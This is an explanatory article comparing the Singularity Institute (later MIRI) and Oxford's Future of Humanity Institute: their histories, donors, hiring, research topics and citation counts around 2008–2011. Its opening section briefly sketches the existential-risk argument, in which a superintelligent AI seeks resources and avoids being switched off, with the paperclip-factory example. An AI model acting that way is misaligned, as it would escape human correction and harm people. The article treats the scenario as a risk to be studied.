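# The Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: academic credibility compared

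## The two institutes and why they were compared

The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were small research organisations that did most of the organised work on the danger of advanced artificial intelligence in the 2000s and early 2010s. The Singularity Institute, an independent American charity funded by donations, began in 2000 and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. FHI was a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. The two institutes made much the same case about AI, but only FHI did so from within academia. Around 2011, people who took the case seriously began to ask which institute deserved their support.

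Both institutes worked on *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The argument that AI poses such a risk begins with the possibility that engineers may one day build a machine that outthinks people at nearly everything, including designing AI. Its abilities could then grow very fast. Because intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, the machine would not automatically become kinder as it became more intelligent. Whatever its goal, it would probably get further with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Even a machine with an innocent goal could therefore do enormous harm. Bostrom's best-known example, which the journalist Tom Ough (2025) retells in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, is an AI that has the job of improving a paperclip factory and ends up turning the earth, and then more and more of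 space, into paperclip plants.

For most of this period nobody could test any of that. Nothing remotely like today's systems existed, and serious scientists found the idea too far-fetched to worry about, according to a New York Times profile of the Singularity Institute's founder, syndicated in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*. Someone who came across the argument in 2005 could check the reasoning but had no experimental evidence to check it against, so it mattered a good deal who was making it.

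### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky had no degree. He left school for good after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and taught himself computer science. On 27 July 2000, when he was twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), as Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records. The "singularity" in the name is a hypothetical future point when AI surpasses human intelligence.

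The founders wanted to bring that point closer. In its own history, MIRI describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral, which left little reason to wait.

By the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky had accepted that a good outcome would take work. His target was a very capable AI whose goals are compatible with human interests. He called this *Friendly AI*, and used the same term for the theory needed to build it. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for general readers, describes an AI whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". Yudkowsky's longer *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) sets out the design features and cognitive architecture that such a machine would need. The Singularity Institute published it directly rather than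 through a journal or university press. When a draft went out that April, the institute announced it to "the academic and futurist communities", and Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, signed the message as Research Fellow.

He was still in a hurry, though. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done if they had worked. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI in 2001 but did not stop until then, he writes, because he had not believed on a gut level that failure could kill him. In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, a programming language it had launched two years earlier to help build a superhuman AI.

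According to the same essay, people who hoped to build a general AI respected those who wrote code, and anyone who admitted to not being ready to write it lost status at once. So Yudkowsky probably lost some standing among AI enthusiasts when he turned to safety, well before anyone thought of comparing him with Oxford.

Until 2006, the institute's tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the official plan was still to build AI, though safely, for several years after Yudkowsky's change of heart. The 2007 filing added support for a wider research community. From 2010, the filings put developing the *theory* of safe self-improving AI first.

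Yudkowsky remained the institute's main thinker while others ran it. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. Under Emerson, the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor, and held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in 2006. Michael Vassar was president from 2009 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. The Timelines chronology credits Muehlhauser with making the organisation more professional and improving its relations with donors and AI researchers.

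The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013, under Muehlhauser. It had sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate body, the previous December, and had agreed to give up a name that invited confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) also gave a reason related to academic standing. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI noted that university departments tend to have very general names, and its examples included the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Institute for Advanced Study.

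### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom had the credentials that Yudkowsky lacked, and more of them than most philosophers. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists degrees from Gothenburg, Stockholm and King's College London in subjects from mathematical logic to astrophysics, followed by a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick chose the dissertation for a Routledge series of outstanding theses. Bostrom lectured at Yale for two years and came to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2003 on a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship. By then he had published in *Mind*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Philosophical Quarterly*.

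Bostrom's Oxford fellowship gave him a way to reach James Martin, a rich IT entrepreneur who had written more than a hundred books, many about the future. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund future-minded research at the university, and Bostrom made his case to Oxford's development office. According to institute legend, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner and enthralled him, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and nobody now remembers which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded FHI for three years.

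Martin hardly needed persuading that the subject mattered. In a statement about his new Oxford school, which the Institute for the Future reproduced, he spoke of "risks and problems which could threaten the future of humanity itself". Ordinary academic funders would have been harder to persuade. Anders Sandberg (2024), a neuroscientist and futurist who was one of FHI's longest-serving members, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that such funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in some discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. The Singularity Institute soon had a wealthy backer too. Thiel began to play an important part in its funding in December 2005, when he offered to match donations up to $100,000. Martin's money, unlike Thiel's, went through Oxford and brought the university's name with it.

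On his first web page for the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom promised "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". He had three salaried researchers. One was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, who arrived in January 2006 after an interview with members of the philosophy faculty. He was not on FHI's payroll at first; the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's page for him lists him at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a neighbouring group, until 2007. Ough also names Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, among Bostrom's first choices. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, another early fellow, was writing with Bostrom by 2007.

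These few people became part of the university's routine almost at once. By June 2006 the *BEP Newsletter* (2006), from Oxford's Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, was advertising weekly graduate seminars on topics relevant to FHI and describing the institute as one of the James Martin projects at the Philosophy Faculty. FHI's largest subject in its early years was the ethics of human enhancement. Its topics were mostly outside AI, which became central only around 2010.

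### The same circle

The Oxford philosophers came to AI risk through the same online community as the internet futurists. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians, a group of *transhumanists*, people who hope to use technology to extend human life and improve human bodies and minds radically. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer who later worked at FHI, was also a member. Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom, and in 2001 his institute circulated its draft on Friendly AI to the Extropians' mailing list, among other places.

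Besides the mailing list, the institutes were linked through the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded in 1998 and whose annual conferences the Singularity Institute sponsored in 2004 and 2005. The origin of the paperclip example is disputed, since Yudkowsky maintains that Bostrom's version rests on a misunderstanding of one of Yudkowsky's ideas.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's one real disagreement came early. In 2001, Bostrom was already writing about machine intelligence as a possible existential risk, while Yudkowsky was still trying to build it quickly. After Yudkowsky changed his mind, they held broadly the same view of the danger. The remaining difference was that FHI studied many possible futures, while the Singularity Institute concentrated on one.

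The two institutes differed more as institutions than in their ideas, so comparing them helps show the effect of academic standing. The comparison is imperfect because they also had different founders, and Bostrom had a doctorate and journal papers before FHI existed. If scholars listened to him more readily than to Yudkowsky, that would have been partly true even if neither institute had existed.

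### Academic credibility, and the donors who weighed it

A claim has *academic credibility* when scholars, and people who rely on them, are ready to take it seriously because of who made it, where they made it, and what checks it passed. This is different from being right, since a weak argument in a good journal will have some credibility even though a sound one on a mailing list may have none.

People disagreed sharply about whether the Singularity Institute's lack of academic credibility was evidence of anything. Sympathisers could say that universities are conservative and had found the institute too strange. One commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay wrote that AI researchers ignored him because his methodology was "misguided to the point of silliness and vague to the point of uselessness", not because academia shuts out radical research. On that view, the low credibility was deserved.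 Both explanations could be partly true, and a count of degrees and affiliations cannot separate them.

Credibility of this kind has several sources. The most visible is a university post. It gives researchers an *affiliation*, a formal tie they may list beside their names, which shows strangers that an appointments panel has vetted them. The salary also gives them time to do the work. Publications are another source, especially those that pass *peer review*, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal or academic press accepts it. Other scholars can also cite them without embarrassment. An *endorsement*, a public statement by a qualified outsider that an organisation's arguments or work are sound, can help a group that has neither posts nor papers.

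Association is looser than any of these. People who write, speak or live with respected scholars gain a little of their standing, even without any endorsement. Sandberg and Bostrom lodged for a time with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of his time. Yudkowsky gained standing from Bostrom. Ough treats the paper they later wrote together as the moment Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia.

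Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the American charity evaluator GiveWell, drew some of the same distinctions when he interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute in February 2011. In the interview notes (GiveWell, 2011), he treated affiliations and endorsements as two ways the institute could become more credible to him. He added a third, impressive achievements, which did not depend on universities. By this he meant success at something that many had tried and few had managed, and he saw little of it at the institute.

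Karnofsky wanted to know where charitable money should go, as did nearly everyone else who assessed the institutes around this time. Each ran on well under a million dollars a year, so an individual donor could make a noticeable difference. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), written by someone who had no connection with the Singularity Institute and had never given to it, reviewed the institute's finances on the community blog LessWrong. Kaj Sotala posted the direct comparison, *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, there on 25 September 2011. He wanted to know which organisation would make better use of his donations, so he tallied what each had produced over the three years. He leaned towards FHI, with the reservation that it was less tightly focused on AI.

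Muehlhauser, who had joined the Singularity Institute a few months earlier, replied that the two were complementary and that FHI's place at Oxford could lend "great credibility" to the whole effort. Another commenter under Sotala's post observed that FHI seemed to have started with academic respect and moved towards existential risk, while the Singularity Institute had started with existential risk and was moving towards academic respect. This fairly describes what the two had published, but it fits Bostrom less well, since he wrote his paper on existential risks three years before he began running FHI.

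## Money, hiring and the choice of research topics

The two institutes had similar amounts of money when donors began comparing them. Sotala put the Singularity Institute's revenue at $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. His figure for FHI was about $711,000 for the year to September 2009, which a reader had estimated from FHI's annual report. Rich individuals supplied most of the money at both institutes. FHI's money passed through Oxford, which had rules about whom FHI could hire and expectations about what its researchers would write. The Singularity Institute could spend its donations more or less as it liked.

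### The donors

In his history of FHI, Sandberg lists its main funders before 2016. The largest was the school that James Martin had funded, later renamed the Oxford Martin School.

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
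| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

A private donor also added £225,000 to the second Martin School grant. Sandberg estimated that the school provided 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, Amlin 20% and private donors 20%.

The school's own money came from philanthropy. Martin later added to his founding gift by pledging $50 million to match new donations from others. According to the James Martin 21st Century School's *summer newsletter 2010* (2010), the matching scheme opened in March 2009, during the financial crisis, and drew more than 35 applications, from which the school chose 19 projects. The school continued to fund FHI until 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

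According to Sandberg's percentages, about four-fifths of FHI's money came from philanthropists and the rest from an insurer. His figures include no public research grants, even though the European Union paid for FHI's first major project. FHI shared that project with the neighbouring Uehiro Centre, so the grant may have gone through the centre's accounts.

According to FHI's annual report for 2008–09, which the same reader quoted under Sotala's post, about half the budget came from Martin's school and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists". One unnamed person gave £161,308 of the roughly £231,000 in donations. Martin's school and this donor therefore provided about 85% of FHI's budget, and FHI would have been in serious trouble if either had stopped funding it.

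The Singularity Institute also got a large share of its money from one donor, Peter Thiel. According to GiveWell's notes of a February 2011 conversation, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

The institute was far poorer before the large donors arrived. *SIAI—An Examination*, a review of its tax filings, gives a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. The institute then paid Yudkowsky through research grants rather than a salary. Its income began to rise in 2006, and in 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The reviewer had expected to find many small donors and acknowledged that he had been wrong. The institute also had less than a year's spending in reserve, and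 a theft in 2009 had reduced that reserve further.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a newer donor. According to the staff, he spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found nobody, and became a donor and open supporter.

Smaller gifts came mostly from readers of LessWrong, and some were prompted by the long Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking that Yudkowsky was writing. In August 2011 he promised readers an early chapter if the institute's summer appeal reached $50,000. One reader who had planned to decide on the last day gave $1,000 at once because of the promise. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser credited the story with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in that appeal.

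The Singularity Institute had no academic standing, but donors could see its finances more easily than FHI's. As an American charity, it filed public tax returns that anyone could download. Readers of Sotala's post could not find an equivalent for FHI, so they pieced its budget together from old annual reports.

### What a researcher cost

Carl Shulman, whom the Singularity Institute had recently hired as a researcher, wrote on LessWrong that, last he had heard, $200,000 would fund a postdoctoral researcher at FHI for two years. That covered salary and benefits, office space, support services and travel.

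FHI evidently spent much of its budget on things other than pay. The reader who had found the budget could account for only about £180,000 in salaries out of some £460,000, and asked where the rest had gone. Shulman replied that the university and the department charged FHI for the use of their facilities, perhaps including a high rent, and also took a cut of many grants. FHI had to cover conferences, travel and pension contributions as well. Donations to FHI therefore helped fund Oxford as well as research. The £280,000 gap is only a rough figure, since the reader took the salaries from an older budget and suspected he had misread its tables.

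According to that older budget, a research fellow at FHI earned around £45,000 (about $69,000 at the exchange rate the reader used) and Bostrom around £50,000 (about $77,000). The Singularity Institute told Karnofsky in 2011 that it paid Yudkowsky $80,000, Michael Vassar $60,000, its chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Yudkowsky and Bostrom earned about the same, while Salamon, who worked in one of the most expensive parts of the United States, earned roughly half as much as an FHI research fellow.

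The institute's visiting fellows cost even less. Most received only room and board, though a few also got $1,500 a month. The whole programme cost about $15,000 a month.

The Singularity Institute could have paid Salamon's salary for more than five years for the cost of one Oxford postdoc. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because Shulman's figure for the postdoc included overheads and Salamon's salary did not, but overheads alone can't explain so large a difference. The institute was relying on people who would accept low pay because they believed in its mission.

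That limited whom the Singularity Institute could attract, and for a time it had no pressing use for more money anyway. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they had no immediate plans for extra funding, though a real project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. FHI could use more money because it wanted more research staff.

### Who could get a job

FHI could not choose its staff freely, because Oxford's appointment panels included faculty from outside the institute. Sandberg writes that this constrained some hires, because candidates had to produce work that the outside members and the wider academic community could understand. Senior people from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to appoint, a problem for an institute meant to be interdisciplinary. Sandberg also complains that the university's rules excluded anyone without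 a conventional academic background, by which he means something like a postdoc at an elite university, and that this sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. The same rules would have excluded Yudkowsky, who had no degree.

A hiring panel like FHI's is good at finding able academics but less good at finding people who will work on the danger of AI. When FHI advertised for a research fellow around 2010, more than 170 people applied, and the post went to Eric Mandelbaum. One of Sotala's readers pointed out that Mandelbaum mainly worked on the philosophy of mind and had written on John Locke's answer to a puzzle about perception. By September 2011 he had left for an ordinary philosophy job. He had done nothing wrong. The panel was able to judge philosophical ability, and he was a strong philosopher.

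In a 2011 comment that Sotala reposted, Bostrom described having to choose between a weaker researcher with a long record in the field and a slightly stronger one who might do irrelevant work. Shulman saw "some hits and some misses" among FHI's recent hires from the standpoint of existential risk. Sotala summarised his estimate as one researcher of the calibre of Sandberg or Toby Ord for every two or three people hired. At $200,000 per hire, finding one such researcher would cost $400,000 to $600,000.

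FHI tried people out on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg writes that dismissing someone was "basically impossible within the University", but a contract could run out. He thinks FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. Shulman's estimate is similar, although it covers only a handful of early hires, and people leave for many reasons. A single bad hire mattered a great deal in so small a group. FHI's research staff consisted of only Bostrom and Sandberg for half of the period from 2008 to 2010, when one fellow was on maternity leave and another post was empty.

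The Singularity Institute had none of these rules, and Luke Muehlhauser's career there is the clearest example of what it could do without them. He was living in Los Angeles and writing for LessWrong, and did not think he was special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow. Louie Helm, then a volunteer at the institute, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply. Within nine months of that first contact, Muehlhauser had been an intern, a researcher and the executive director.

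The institute's supporters helped to pay for Muehlhauser's move from visiting fellow to full-time employee. *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011), an appeal posted on LessWrong that August and named after his screen name, asked readers to donate towards hiring him and to write something like "Yay for Luke!" on the cheque. It listed his work as a visiting fellow and what he might do next, such as writing research papers and a report on unsolved problems in Friendly AI. One person gave $10,000, another gave $2,000, and a third pledged $1,000 a month. These donors had read his posts for months, and some had met him at a training camp. They knew far more about his work than donors typically know about a new employee, though they were also fans of his.

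By November, Vassar was leaving to start a medical company and the institute needed a new leader. Muehlhauser says he was the favourite choice. A questioner on LessWrong asked whether it might look bad to have a recent intern in charge. Muehlhauser was not very worried, and said one of the beauties of the institute was that you did not have to "pay your dues" there. He said the leadership would put competent and committed people wherever they could do the most good, regardless of how long they had been there or whether they had a doctorate.

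The decision to promote Muehlhauser is hard to fault. He had already spent more than a hundred hours working with the staff on the institute's first strategic plan, and the organisation improved under him. An Oxford panel would not have taken the chance. But one good appointment is little evidence of how reliable the institute's hiring method was, and that method depended heavily on the judgement of a few people who already agreed about most things.

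Nobody outside the institute had to approve an appointment. The nearest thing to a check was an argument in the comments on LessWrong, where readers could question a decision but had no power to delay it. Under the appeal for Muehlhauser's salary, a reader demanded evidence for the staff's claim that the rationality training camp he had helped to teach had worked. Muehlhauser replied that participants had filled in surveys, but that the before-and-after results would take time and the staff were too busy to publish more for now. Salamon added that the comparison group was made up of applicants who had passed the first round of selection but failed the last, so the two groups had differed from the start. The questions were good, and some readers were plainly unsatisfied with the answers.

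Independent assessment of staff mattered to outsiders such as Karnofsky, who said in February 2011 that he had little sense of whether the Singularity Institute had the right team. FHI could point to an outside panel that had compared its new fellow with 170 other people. The Singularity Institute could only ask Karnofsky to trust its judgement of its staff or read their work and judge for himself.

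The lack of structure also made a job at the Singularity Institute riskier. The institute had no grades to climb and no parent organisation to move within, so advancement depended on what a very small group needed at the time. When Muehlhauser became director, the research team lost one of its few members, and he pleaded for replacements in the same video. FHI renewed few contracts, so its researchers had little security either, but they left with an Oxford post on their CVs, which was easier to explain to a university hiring committee than years at the Singularity Institute.

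Oxford's control over posts also meant that a faculty able to veto one appointment could stop FHI from hiring altogether, as it did in 2020. Nobody seems to have worried about this in 2011.

### What the staff worked on

Martin asked for little. He took a special interest in FHI and spoke up for it when he visited Oxford. Within his school, FHI's job was to look for long-term problems, while other institutes dealt with narrower ones. The school's director, Ian Goldin, wanted research to have some use for policy, which suited FHI well enough.

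Other funding was tied to a particular subject. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people. It ran from 2006 to 2008, and the Oxford team, made up of FHI and the Uehiro Centre, studied the improvement of the mind. Sandberg says openly that FHI would produce the reports and papers the grant required, its "deliverables", and use the project to protect its work on the questions it really cared about.

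The partnership with Amlin, which began in 2013, took FHI further from its main interests. Insurers around the world rely on the same few imperfect mathematical models of catastrophes. If a model is wrong, many companies will make the same mistake at once, much as banks did before the financial crisis of 2007–08. FHI and Amlin studied how this might happen and by 2015 had devised a way of scoring the risk. The question was a good one and somewhat related to catastrophe, but Sandberg concedes that it "was not a natural fit". FHI later handed the work over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

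Even the second Martin School grant, for research on the long-range effects of technology, had unexpected results. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used the programme to study which jobs machines might take over, and produced the widely repeated estimate that 47% of jobs could be at risk. The programme also brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher who contributed much to the success of FHI's later AI conferences.

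Bostrom had already told potential donors in 2011 why FHI's output was so scattered. He wrote that FHI did not have enough unrestricted money from private philanthropists, so "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that this forced its researchers to do some work that was less relevant to the problems they thought important. He added that it would be a pity if donors then held that work against FHI. When asked about extra donations, he said "a high fraction" of the money would go to research that people at the Singularity Institute would value.

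He was asking for money at the time, so he had a reason to blame the grant-makers. Sandberg gives much the same explanation and had no donors to please in 2024, but as a close colleague he is not an independent source. His own figures also show that FHI relied mainly on the Martin School and private gifts before Amlin became involved. If academic grants were such a small part of its income, they can explain only some of the dispersion.

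The need to look respectable to other academics may have mattered as much. Sandberg writes that in the early years FHI's members felt strong pressure to produce papers that were "academically legible", meaning that scholars in an existing field would recognise them as contributions to it. Human enhancement already had journals and an audience in practical ethics, but in 2006 the danger of superintelligent machines had very little of either. Researchers on short contracts would soon need other jobs, so they had good reason to choose the subject that other philosophers understood.

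Bostrom and Sandberg had been interested in enhancement since their days among the transhumanists, so the work was not purely a chore, and Sandberg continued related work after FHI had moved on. FHI turned towards AI when its members concluded that enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that its chapter on AI kept growing. The second Martin School grant arrived in 2011, after Bostrom's interest had already shifted, and let FHI act on the change. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety.

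In February 2011 the Singularity Institute's work, as staff described it to Karnofsky, ranged well beyond Friendly AI, even though the institute had no grant-maker or faculty to satisfy. Yudkowsky, its highest-paid employee, was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the scientific literature on subjects such as nutrition. Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, and two others were preparing material for a conference on general AI. The visiting fellows were working on models of friendliness, and on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations and what that implies about humanity's chances of settling other star systems.

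A few years earlier, the institute had provided the first funding for OpenCog, a project to build general AI, while Ben Goertzel was the institute's director of research. By September 2011, Goertzel had left and the institute had dropped that line of work. Its staff admitted to Karnofsky that they had changed direction a lot, and gave this as one reason they had so little to show outsiders.

Freedom from academic funders did not make the Singularity Institute's research focused. The institute could abandon a project as soon as it stopped believing in the work, whereas FHI had to finish what it had promised the EU. But because the institute had no deadlines or deliverables, its abandoned projects could leave nothing that anyone else could use.

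Muehlhauser defended the time spent on rationality. He argued that nobody can run a trial superintelligence, so people have to reason their way to the right answer in advance, and they will do it badly unless they learn to overcome ordinary biases. He added that the rationality writing had brought in supporters, some of whom went on to work on AI. This second argument resembles FHI's case for human enhancement, since in both places a more popular subject helped to support a less popular one.

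By the end of 2011 the institute planned to move most of its rationality work into a separate organisation, after which Yudkowsky would return to AI full time. Muehlhauser said that if someone gave him $100 million, he would probably put the institute's case to the world's best mathematicians, physicists and AI researchers in person, and offer enough money to hire any who agreed. He estimated that the institute had already done the thinking for 30 or 40 papers but had nobody to write them.

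## Publications and citations

FHI was well ahead of the Singularity Institute by the usual academic measures. The Singularity Institute's publications page listed only 15 items for 2008 to 2010, and Google Scholar showed a single citation to all of them together. How far ahead FHI was depends on what one counts, so this section goes through the comparison that Sotala posted in September 2011 step by step.

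### Sotala's count

Sotala looked only at what each institute had produced and ignored successes such as raising money or hiring staff. For FHI he relied on its own achievement report for 2008–2010. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so he gathered most of its achievements from its blog. He took citation counts directly from Google Scholar and warned that they included self-citations and some pages that should not count, and that papers from 2010 had had little time to attract citations.

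| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters | 15 items, including working papers and one piece of software |
| Citations | 59, to the journal articles | 1 |
| Talks | 95 | far fewer, not counted |
| Media appearances | about 100 | far fewer, not counted |
| Policy advice | 23 groups or events | none listed |
| Online writing | none listed | essays of about a million words, and a forum with over a million visitors |

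Sotala thought Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, might well have had more impact than all the papers from both institutes, but he had no way to measure this. Both institutes claimed credit for the forum LessWrong, and Sotala gave the credit to the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had done so much to create it. Bostrom or Sandberg had advised organizations including the World Economic Forum, the UK Home Office and an American intelligence research agency.

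FHI claimed three books in its achievement report, but these were only two titles, one of them new. The hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Savulescu, were counted separately. The third book was a paperback of *Anthropic Bias*, which Bostrom had first published in 2002.

FHI also left out *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press collection that comes first on FHI's own list of its books. It is not among the three, though it would have helped FHI's case. The dates may explain the omission. FHI described the report as covering a "two-year period" and wrote that Eric Mandelbaum had been in his post for two months. He arrived in June 2010, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, so FHI probably finished the report around August 2010, and the two years would have begun at about the time the book came out.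 If so, Sotala was comparing roughly two years of FHI's work with three years of the Singularity Institute's, which favors the Singularity Institute.

The missing book also affects the Singularity Institute's count, because Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters. In April 2011 a LessWrong reader checked Google Scholar and found that both had more citations than Yudkowsky's older introduction to Bayesian reasoning, which several academic papers had already cited. Sotala found no citations for 14 of the institute's 15 items, so he can't have included these chapters. The institute's actual citation total was therefore higher than one, though its most-cited work of the period had appeared in a book edited from Oxford.

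FHI was prolific from the beginning. Sandberg reports that between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, with another 32 journal papers in preparation. That is a very large output for a director and three salaried researchers in 21 months. Some of the work must have begun before FHI existed, since journals can take a year or more to print a paper, and some of it was owed to FHI's funders. Even so, the Singularity Institute's output never reached that order of magnitude.

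### How the gap changes

FHI's publications had 59 citations, and the Singularity Institute's had one. But 39 of FHI's citations were to a single article, "Cognitive Enhancement: Methods, Ethics, Regulatory Challenges", by Bostrom and Sandberg. A journal published it in 2009, but Bostrom had put a draft on his website in 2006, which gave other scholars five years to find it. Without this article, FHI's total falls to 20. The next most cited, a paper on how to assess very unlikely disasters, had five citations, and none of the others had more than three.

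Sotala then added the *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap, which FHI had not highlighted. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote it in 2008 to set out what it would take to scan a human brain and run it as software. Its 15 citations bring FHI's total back up to 35.

Adjusting for budget narrows the gap only slightly, because FHI's yearly income of about $711,000 was only a third more than the Singularity Institute's average of $527,000. If those years were typical, FHI had 4.9 citations for every $100,000 of yearly income and the Singularity Institute had 0.19, a ratio of about 26 to 1.

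The gap shrinks much more when only work on AI counts, because that excludes the enhancement article and the paper on unlikely disasters. Sotala did not name the 20 least-cited articles, which had 15 citations between them, so FHI's total depends on how many of them were about AI. It depends even more on whether the brain emulation roadmap counts as AI work. An emulated brain would be a kind of machine intelligence, and one that could run fast and in many copies would raise some of the same worries. But nobody would have to design its goals from scratch, which is the problem Friendly AI is supposed to solve.

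| What counts | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| All highlighted journal articles | 59 | 1 |
| Without the enhancement article | 20 | 1 |
| With the brain emulation roadmap added | 35 | 1 |
| The same, per $100,000 of yearly income | 4.9 | 0.19 |
| Work on AI, including the roadmap | 15 to 30 | 1 |
| Work on AI, without the roadmap | 0 to 15 | 1 |

The true figures for AI are probably near the bottom of those ranges, since Sandberg writes that AI was not a core part of FHI's academic research before about 2010. A donor who cared only about AI, and did not count brain emulation, might have found no measurable difference between the institutes. The ratios are also fragile, because one more citation for the Singularity Institute would have halved them all.

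FHI issued the roadmap as a technical report, not as a journal article. FHI's *Archived Papers* describes this format as being for work too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for journals. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility Indifference* (2010), one of FHI's few early works directly about controlling an AI's goals, came out in the same series. The roadmap, FHI's second most cited paper of the period, therefore had no more formal peer review than a paper on the Singularity Institute's website. It did have Oxford's name on the cover and two authors with doctorates, and the effect of those credentials cannot be separated from the quality of the work using citation counts.

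### What the critics of the count got right

Sotala had already pointed out that citations take time to accumulate. A philosophy paper from 2010 could be excellent and still have no citations by September 2011, so all of the numbers are small and unreliable. But the delay doesn't explain why the Singularity Institute's numbers are lower than FHI's, because its papers were no newer on the whole. Even without the enhancement article, FHI's articles averaged about one citation each, while the Singularity Institute's items averaged one for every fifteen.

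David Althaus, a LessWrong reader, objected that much of FHI's work had little to do with existential risk, so its citation total could mislead. He pointed to several of FHI's research associates, including Milan Ćirković, who he thought worked mainly on theoretical physics. The AI-only figures show that Althaus's general point was right, but Ćirković was a poor example because he had edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom. The associates were also unpaid, according to an FHI annual report that Sotala looked up, so donors were not funding their physics research.

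This objection helps the Singularity Institute more with donors than with academics. Citations to a paper on enhancement don't directly make AI safer, but they help build a philosopher's reputation. Readers who found Bostrom's work on enhancement sensible had a reason to read his next paper, even if it was about superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky had no such readership in universities.

Another reader, JoshuaZ, doubted that FHI deserved credit for everything its members wrote. He said that academics who join an institute often continue work they would have done anyway, adjusting it slightly to fit. This seems likely for the unpaid associates, who had jobs elsewhere, but is less convincing for the salaried staff, whom FHI paid for their time.

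The media figures also had problems. JoshuaZ noted that press coverage of the Singularity Summits often focused on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity, which was not the institute's main concern. Carl Shulman replied that FHI's coverage should be discounted too, since many of its appearances were quotes on peripheral subjects. He added that a recent Summit in New York had drawn close to a thousand people, including scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, and that the talks there were more substantial than those the press reported. A third reader thought the events were not comparable, because the Summits were meant for the public and FHI's conferences for academics.

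The Singularity Institute's defenders had their strongest argument in the essays. As one commenter put it, citations are easier to count than converts, so anyone who compares the two will tend to overrate citations. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) made the bolder claim that the Sequences and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story had raised more awareness of AI risk than a set of clear academic papers normally would, though he admitted that this was only his impression.

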